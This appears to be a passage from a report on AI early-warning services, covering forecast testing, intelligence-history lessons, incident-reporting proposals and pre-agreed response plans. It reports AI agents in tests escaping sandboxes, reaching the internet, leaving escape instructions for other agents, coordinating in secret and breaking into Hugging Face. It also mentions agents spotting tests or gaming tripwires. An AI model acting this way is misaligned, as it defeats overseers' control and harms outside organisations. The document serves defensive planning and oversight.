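Values of a below 1 make forecasts less extreme. With a = 0.5, a forecast of 99% falls to 91%, which is sensible for an overconfident system. But a forecast of 0.1% rises to 3%, thirty times as high. If a pause is worthwhile above 1%, the correction would stop a test that the original forecast would have allowed. Setting a lower limit of 5% on forecasts would stop every test. A service should fit a separate correction for low probabilities if it has enough outcomes. Otherwise it should leave them unchanged and say that it has not been able to check them.

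### Testing a system on events that hardly ever happen

A service can test whether its system would have foreseen the Hugging Face breach by giving it only the documents that existed on 27 June 2026 and asking for a probability, then adding each later day's documents and asking again. The test should also include weeks in which similar alerts were not followed by a breach, because otherwise a system that always predicts disaster would get a perfect score.

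The outcome can leak into the test, so the model's training data must end before the event, as it must in a replay of Pearl Harbor. Telling a newer model to ignore the outcome doesn't work. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment that found a 52% gap in Brier scores when researchers asked models to pretend not to know the outcomes.

Even then, the search tools may reveal the answer. A web page dated May can contain a paragraph that somebody added in August, so a frozen archive is safer than a live search with a date filter. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) claimed to match superforecasters, based largely on a replay, and estimated that 1.65% of its search results contained leaked information. If the leaks were spread evenly, a system that reads 30 results per question would have about a 39% chance of seeing at least one. They probably cluster on certain questions, so the real chance would be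 lower.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka et al., 2025) identifies a subtler leak in the choice of questions. Suppose a test made in 2026 uses only questions with known answers, and one asks whether an event will happen before 2040. The answer must be yes, because a "no" could not be known until 2040. A system that notices this can score well without knowing anything about the event. The test should include only questions whose deadlines have passed.

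Planted test signals avoid the problem of known outcomes. Staff invent a danger, write the documents it would leave behind, and add them to the system's normal intake. They might plant a job advert, an odd network log and an employee's post that together suggest a developer has lost control of an agent. For each planted case, they should write a harmless version that differs in one important detail, to check that the system isn't reacting to the documents' style. If the system catches 18 of 20 planted cases, its true catch rate for such cases is probably between 68% and 99%.

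Planted signals may be easier to spot than real ones, because the people who write them base them on what they already think a danger looks like. The system may also detect that it is being tested and read more carefully than usual. Planted signals can also be mistaken for real ones, as NORAD's simulated attack was in 1979. Staff need to keep a sealed list of every planted document and check it before sending any warning.

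Near misses provide more real outcomes to score than disasters do. Suppose a serious disaster happens once in ten years, but developers disclose twenty near misses a year. After two years, a warning service would have about forty near misses to score and probably no disaster. It could forecast how many developers, or which ones, will report unauthorised internet access by their agents next quarter. But the score would partly measure how well the service predicts disclosure, and skill at predicting near misses will transfer to disasters only if the two have similar causes.

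Researchers can also test forecasts about AI agents by running the same situation repeatedly, which Cold War analysts could not do. A service could ask its system to predict which of 1,000 sealed test runs will end in an attempt to break out, then score the predictions the next day. The Forecasting Research Institute is doing something similar with a computer strategy game, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026). Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see how the distribution of outcomes shifts.

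Finally, a warning must come early enough to use. Lead time is the interval between when the system's probability passes the threshold for action and the last moment when acting would help. On 19 July 2026 OpenAI's responders needed about five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests after an alert, so a correct warning four hours before the damage would have come too late. Lead time means little without the false-alarm rate, because a system that raises an alarm every day will have a long lead time for every event. A service could report, for instance, that its system gave at least two days' notice in 14 of 20 replayed cases, with three false alarms a month.

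### From ordinary questions to unprecedented ones

A good score on car sales and elections is some evidence of sound judgment, but those questions have plentiful base rates and quick feedback. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, argued that excellent forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions about AI. The AI systems that now match them have the same limitation. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* notes that the benchmark's resolved questions are mostly those with the shortest horizons.

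Forecasters are usually accurate, but they seem to be less so about AI progress. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, that year. AI has since done so. One such surprise is weak evidence of bias, because events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. But Alexander writes that forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, although he notes that some experts don't think there is a real problem. If forecasters do consistently underestimate AI progress, a warning service that relies on them will tend to warn too late about new capabilities, even if they are well calibrated on other topics.

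In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about long-term risks to humanity, including AI. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored them on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate. An early-warning service therefore can't use those scores to decide which group to believe about the more distant risks.

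Warnings also depend on conditional forecasts. An official wants to know both how large the danger is now and how far it will fall if the company pauses its tests. When the institute tested this about a year ago, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts whom Alexander consulted expect this ability to improve gradually as models get smarter. They think the systems are still worse at it than top superforecasters, but would not guess more precisely how good they are now.

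For the rarest dangers, the record may never be long enough to reveal a large error. Suppose a service gives a 0.1% chance to each of ten separate catastrophes every year, and the true chance of each is 1%. After five years there is still a 60% chance that none has happened (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.60), and the service will look well calibrated even though its estimates were ten times too low. The service should disclose this limit in its confidence statement. "About 2%, with low confidence" becomes more informative if the service adds that it has scored 400 forecasts about ordinary events in the AI industry and none about an event of this kind.

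## Delivering a warning that gets acted on

An accurate warning does no good if the person who could act on it doesn't believe it. Several governments had this problem in the months before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

### The warnings about Ukraine

By the autumn of 2021, American intelligence had satellite images of Russian forces gathering near Ukraine and information about how Russia planned to use those forces. In November, President Biden sent William Burns, the CIA's director, to Moscow to tell Russia that the United States knew about its plans. The American and British governments then, unusually, published much of their intelligence while the danger was still growing.

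On 3 December the *Washington Post* reported that, according to a US document with satellite photographs, Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops early in the new year. On 22 January Britain named a Ukrainian politician it said Moscow was considering as head of a puppet government. On 3 February the United States said Russia planned to film a fake Ukrainian attack, with actors and corpses, as an excuse for war. Biden said on 18 February that he was convinced Putin had decided to invade, and that Kyiv was a target. The invasion began six days later.

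French and German officials could see the troops too, but many doubted that Putin would launch a full invasion. Bruno Kahl, who ran Germany's foreign intelligence service, was in Kyiv when the attack began and had to leave by road. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, said afterwards that French intelligence services had thought that conquering Ukraine would have a monstrous cost and that Russia had other options. They were right about the cost, but they predicted Putin's choice from their own estimate of it, while he expected a much easier war.

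The allies also remembered Colin Powell's speech about Iraq. When a reporter asked for evidence of the planned fake video, the State Department's spokesman answered that his statement was the declassified information. The photographs could convince a sceptic that the troops were there, but the claims about Putin's intentions rested on sources that the public and many allied officials could not inspect.

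Ukrainians had further reasons for doubt. They had been fighting Russian-backed forces in the east since 2014, and a similar build-up in the spring of 2021 had ended without an invasion. President Zelensky also feared panic, and later said that warning the public from October onwards would have cost Ukraine $7 billion a month.

The services that foresaw the invasion misjudged the war that followed. American officials expected Kyiv to fall within days. Scott Berrier, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, later told senators that he had questioned the Ukrainians' will to fight and that this had been a bad assessment. The French were closer to the opposite, judging the fighting better than Russia's decision to invade. If a service correctly predicts what an AI model will be able to do, that is little reason to trust its predictions about what criminals will do with the model.

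Unlike the Americans who warned of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, an AI warning service can sometimes demonstrate the danger to a doubtful official. A minister who doesn't believe that a model can take over a company's network could watch it take over a simulated one in a test. The test would not settle whether anybody intends to use the model that way, and in 2022 the allies doubted Putin's intent.

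### Why a good warning can look wrong

In what is called the warning paradox, a warning looks like a false alarm if people act on it and prevent the event. In mid-February 2022, American officials mentioned the 16th as a possible date for Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Russia did not invade that day, and Russian officials mocked them. Perhaps the date was wrong, or publicity led Russia to change it.

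Suppose a service warns about ten tests, each with a 30% chance of ending in a break-in. The developer pauses each test and fixes the problem, which cuts the chance to 3%. About three of the tests would have ended in break-ins without the warnings, but now there is a 74% chance that none will (0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74). If none does, the developer may decide that the service warns too readily. Something like this happened in Israel after the false alarm of May 1973, which raised the standing of Eli Zeira, who had said that no attack would come.

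A bad warning service can also use the paradox as an excuse, claiming to have prevented every disaster it wrongly predicted. To guard against this, the service can state two probabilities in advance, one if the decision-maker acts and one if not. After a pause, investigators can also look for evidence the danger would have left, such as agents' notes about a way out. With AI, they can also run the same agents many times in a sealed copy of the original test. If agents try to break out in 28 of 100 runs, the warning was sound. If they never try, the service should count the warning as a false alarm, unless the copy differs from the original in some way that matters or the agents noticed the change.

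### How close to the leader

An analyst who knows the decision-maker can deliver a warning in a few minutes and learn which decisions are coming up. But the analyst may soften a judgment to keep that access. Politicisation means changing judgments to suit a policy instead of the evidence.

Richard Helms, who led the CIA from 1966, had both experiences within a year. In June 1967 his analysts correctly forecast that Israel would quickly win a war with its neighbours, and President Johnson began inviting him to his Tuesday lunches on the Vietnam War. That autumn CIA analysts thought the enemy in South Vietnam might have around 500,000 people under arms or in support. The American military command would not accept a total above 300,000, partly because a higher one would have suggested that the war was going badly. Helms agreed to an estimate on the military's terms. The enemy launched the Tet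 offensive in January 1968.

The lunches may not have influenced Helms, who may have thought the fight over numbers wasn't worth winning. Politicisation is usually hard to prove because there are other plausible explanations like this one, which is a reason to keep every draft. If the probability falls from 30% to 10% between the analyst's draft and the version that reaches the minister, somebody should have to write down what new evidence justified the change.

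The same problem has begun to appear in AI. According to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), officials at CAISSI, the US government's centre for testing advanced AI, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is an independent division of the Commerce Department. The arrangement could get test results to the president's staff faster, but it could also make it harder for officials to report that a model the White House favours is dangerous, or that one it dislikes is safe.

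### Proposals for AI warning bodies

In an essay carried by the Oman Observer, Jen Easterly, who led the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) from 2021 to 2025, proposed the weekly council mentioned earlier. At its meetings, technical leaders from the AI companies and top intelligence and security officials would discuss incidents, near misses and new capabilities. They would ask which plausible explanation of the week's signals was the most dangerous, and what to do if it were true.

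*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, from the US think tank IAPS, proposes a system more like the one for reporting software flaws. A dual-use capability is one that people could use for harm or defence. Whoever finds one would report it to a central coordinator, which would pass noteworthy reports to "defender" agencies.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues for voluntary sharing. The forum's members (Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed in March 2025 to tell one another about flaws, threats and worrying capabilities. The forum thinks near misses should also be shared voluntarily, because very broad legal reporting duties would bury serious reports and discourage candour.

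*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a stricter plan. A developer would write down why a model was not a threat to national security before releasing it. Any later event that weakened one of those reasons would count as an incident.

| Proposal | Who reports | Who analyses | Who decides | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly council | AI companies and government agencies | The council | One senior White House official | Every week |
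| Coordinated disclosure | Whoever finds the capability | The coordinator, then defender agencies | Defender agencies | Early enough to leave the most time for a response |
| Voluntary sharing | Member companies | Each company | Each company | Continuously |
| Incident regime | Developers | A government agency with power to demand information | The agency, which coordinates containment | Notice within 24 hours |

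Easterly's council is the clearest about who decides. Its official could order more government tests, convene an emergency response or take the matter to the president. Its main weakness is commercial secrecy, since each company would have to describe its worst incidents in front of its rivals. Easterly replies that CISA got fierce competitors to share information about cyberattacks. But those companies were mostly describing what outsiders had done to them, which is less embarrassing than describing what their own agents did. The council could hear from each company separately and discuss only the combined findings together. It would also need an emergency procedure, because OpenAI's agents began breaking into Hugging Face only about three days after they got back onto the internet.

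The danger of coordinated disclosure is what the government might do with the reports. A report that a model can find unknown flaws in widely used software is as useful for attacking foreign networks as for protecting American ones, and the National Security Agency (NSA) does both. The coordinator's files would also be a valuable target for foreign spies. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement lets recipients use shared information only for listed safety and security purposes. A government system could copy that rule, but outsiders would struggle to check whether a secret agency was following it.

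The forum's channel lets each company stay silent about the failures that would worry the others most. Hugging Face, the victim in July, is not one of the six members. The forum also has an interest in arguing for lighter legal duties. Still, its warning about deadlines is reasonable, since a company given 24 hours to explain an incident may send a guess. A law could require a two-line notice within 24 hours and the explanation a month later.

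The incident regime's definition of an incident depends on a document that developers write before public release, but the model that led the attack on Hugging Face was still in training.

All four proposals mainly send information from companies to government or to other companies. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026), Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, argues for a "threat fusion center", partly because companies also need information that the government holds. For example, a developer may know that its model gives good advice on growing viruses, while only an intelligence agency knows that a particular group is trying to grow one. Companies and agencies already have ways to share such information about cyberattacks, but they have almost none for biological weapons, where the relevant intelligence is highly classified.

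Distrust could make this plan fail. On 12 June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic disputed the decision and said it was triggered by a narrow way around the models' safeguards. It restored access on 30 June after reaching an agreement. Hersman calls the episode a "pickup game", in which both sides made up the rules as they went. Other companies will have noticed that information about one flaw could cost them 18 days of sales. She concludes that the two sides need to build trust before the next crisis, but a company's lawyers could instead conclude that it should share less with the government. The government could help by publishing the conditions under which it would restrict a model, so that companies know what they risk by disclosing a flaw.

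### What exists in December 2026

The United States has parts of several of these designs, most of them voluntary. In late September, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord on independent audits and on protections against models getting into systems they shouldn't. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) also reports that American documents now say "super intelligence" because Trump told agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence".

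A White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, adopted its charter on 15 October. It has 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Emil Michael, a senior defence official, will build a system for companies to give early warning of breaches, hacks and other problems. The task force's leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but did not discuss any new laws or rules at their first meeting.

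The next day, NIST, NSA and CISA published the voluntary guidance mentioned earlier, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten practices for companies that train or test advanced agents. It recommends that companies define their warning signs and severity scores beforehand, hold drills, and open an incident-reporting channel to outsiders, which Hugging Face could have used in July.

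On 3 December the task force and the companies set their first deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. They are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and have January deadlines for control standards and board reviews. The underlying accord is not binding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026).

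Companies are getting mixed signals about what will happen if they report incidents. Also on 3 December, the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for prosecutors on judging whether AI companies have adequate compliance programmes, and repeated its commitment to prosecuting misconduct. This adds to companies' fear, described earlier, that a candid incident report will be used against them. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* says the task force has urged agencies to limit the liability of companies that report critical incidents. Emergent sells software, so this claim needs a better source. If it is true, companies would still want prosecutors to promise this in writing.

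The task force has the people Easterly's proposal calls for, but it has four leaders and no single official who must answer each warning. Its chair, Jay Clayton, is the Director of National Intelligence, so the person responsible for an unbiased assessment of the danger also helps make the policy. An intelligence chief can hardly get closer to the decision, and that closeness carries the risk that Helms ran.

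### Warning a rival government

An AI agent that escapes in California could attack a hospital in Shanghai within minutes, and Chinese officials might mistake it for an American attack. In September 2026, after a summit between their presidents, the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold talks in November. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* also reports that economic officials had discussed early warnings of potential threats before the summit.

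*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the sentence that each government published about the channel. The sentences are almost identical, except that the Americans wrote "SI" and the Chinese "AI". Neither sentence defines an incident or sets a time limit for reporting one. *China and the US agree* (Wu, 2026) describes the Chinese statement as light on details.

Blaise Metreweli, the chief of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, said in Doha on 5 December that Britain and China "can agree on crisis hotlines and incident reporting" (Lin, 2026, *UK spy chief seeks AI crisis hotlines with China*), but she announced no agreement (Europeans TODAY, 2026, *Why MI6’s chief wants to talk to China about AI risks*). In the same speech, she said that quiet channels with adversaries are valuable and that adversaries are often just as worried (Metreweli, 2026, *Speech by Blaise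 Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 5 December 2026*).

The Cold War offers a partial model. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. In 1971 they also agreed to notify each other immediately of particular events, such as unidentified objects detected by their missile-warning systems. For AI, the notification agreement matters more than the hotline, because officials will probably wait if they have to decide during a crisis whether to report an event. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* likewise argues that the threshold for alerting other countries must be low enough to leave time for containment.

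A warning by phone also requires someone to answer the call. In February 2023, just after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) therefore recommends that Washington and Beijing get used to talking. Regular exchanges about minor incidents would help officials believe a warning as well as respond to it quickly. If an American official calls to say that an escaped agent is attacking Chinese hospitals and that nobody ordered it, the Chinese official has to decide whether this is true or a cover story. A few earlier calls that turned out to be accurate would be the best available evidence. The American official could also share the network addresses the agent is using, which Chinese engineers could check against their own logs.

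### Actions agreed in advance

OpenAI's responders could have decided how to respond to an alert like the one on 27 June months before it came. The October guidance recommends doing this through a policy that sets out responses to defined scenarios, with software that enforces those responses. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) makes the broader case for having emergency protocols in place before a serious loss of control.

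The table shows a possible plan for a company that tests hacking agents. The time limits are only examples.

| If this happens | Do this | Who acts | Within | Resume when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent reaches the internet from a sealed test | Cut that agent's network access | Software | Seconds | An engineer has closed the route |
| Supposedly isolated agents exchange messages | Pause the test | Duty responder | 30 minutes | Someone outside the testing team has read the messages and approved |
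| Agents gain administrator rights | Stop every test that shares the system | Head of security | 1 hour | A fresh test in a rebuilt system shows no recurrence |
| Agents may have entered another organisation | Tell that organisation and the government | Named executive | 4 hours | Not applicable |

Under the second row, the responders who found the message board in June would have paused the test without first having to prove it was dangerous. The last column would also have delayed the 7 July restart until someone outside the testing team had read the messages.

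Some disaster relief already works this way. In July 2020 the UN's emergency fund released about $5 million to help people in Bangladesh before a flood reached its peak, because officials had agreed beforehand to release the money if the forecast was worrying enough. The managers of such a fund will sometimes spend money on a flood that doesn't come, but they accept that cost in advance, while they are calm.

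Agreeing on a response in advance can also be dangerous. In 1914 Russia's mobilisation set off a German war plan that required an immediate attack on France, and leaders who wanted to slow down found that their generals had no other plan ready. It is therefore best to automate only steps that people can easily reverse, such as pausing a test. Withdrawing a model that hospitals rely on is harder to reverse, so a person should make that decision at the time. An agent with access to the exact trigger might also learn to stay just below it, so the company should keep the plan out of its training data and change some of the tripwires from time to time.

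### A one-page warning

Here is a warning that a service might send to a developer. The people, events and figures are invented.

> Thursday 4 March 2027, 10:00
>
> To: Dana Reyes, director of testing, Developer A
>
> From: Martin Okafor, duty warning analyst
>
> Decision needed: We need you to decide by 18:00 today whether to postpone tonight's 20:00 hacking test for 72 hours. Other tests can continue.
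>
> Judgement: If the test starts tonight, there is about a 15% chance that an agent will enter another organisation's systems by Sunday night. If you postpone it and close the internet route described under Evidence, the chance is about 2%. Our confidence is low, because we have few comparable cases.
>
> Evidence: (1) In Wednesday's rehearsal, agents left 31 files telling other agents how to reach the internet. Two of us have read them. Files like these appeared in 14 of the 60 similar tests we know of. Two of those 14 tests ended in a break-in, and none of the other 46 did. (2) The network log shows six attempts to reach outside addresses, all blocked. The same agents made these attempts, so we do not count them as separate evidence.
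>
> Dissent: Ingrid Solberg puts the chance at 4%. She thinks the agents copied the files from an old exercise, and that the blocked attempts show your controls are working.
>
> Gaps: We have not seen the agents' reasoning, and we do not know whether the files existed before Monday. Your staff could answer both questions in about two hours.
>
> Cost: Postponing would cost about $150,000. A break-in would cost about $8 million, mostly to other organisations.
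>
> What would change our view: If the files are older than Monday, we would go below 5%. If any attempt got through, we would go above 50% and ask you to stop all hacking tests.
>
> If you do not reply: The test will not start, under the plan you signed on 11 January.
>
> Afterwards: Whatever you decide, we will run the same agents in a sealed copy next week and send you the result.

The decision comes first because Reyes may read only the top of the page. By the service's figures, postponing would cost $150,000 and reduce the expected loss by about $1 million (13% of $8 million). If Solberg's 4% estimate is right and postponing would still leave a 2% chance, it would reduce the expected loss by only about $160,000, barely more than it costs. So the disagreement affects the decision, and because the warning includes the dissent, Reyes knows she has until the evening to settle it by finding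 out how old the files are.

### What AI may draft and what needs a name

An AI agent could prepare most of this page. It can find the files, count the earlier cases, link each statement to the original record, list the gaps and suggest a probability. It can also notice that the blocked requests came from the same agents as the files, which a tired analyst might miss. Okafor should check the evidence behind the main judgement in the original records, and make his own estimate of the probability, here 15%, before seeing the agent's.

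The dissent has to come from someone who holds it. An AI agent can argue that the danger is smaller, and the service may well want to include that argument, but the service should label the argument as the agent's. If the agent invented a doubtful colleague or softened Solberg's objection, it would mislead Reyes about how far the service agreed.

A named person should also deliver the warning, because an automated message can sit unread among forty others. Okafor should call Reyes, ask her to repeat the deadline, and write down what she decided and why. The call lets her ask how he reached his estimate, and lets him admit that he isn't sure about the old files. He shouldn't sign the warning if only the agent understands the evidence, because he won't be able to answer her questions.

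Naming Reyes matters for the same reason. When a warning is addressed to a whole committee, each member can assume that another will act. Lin reports that Metreweli wants developers to keep a human at the decision point. Software will still have to take the fastest actions, such as cutting off an agent's internet connection within seconds. For those actions, the named person is whoever approved the software's rule, and that person should review each use of it.
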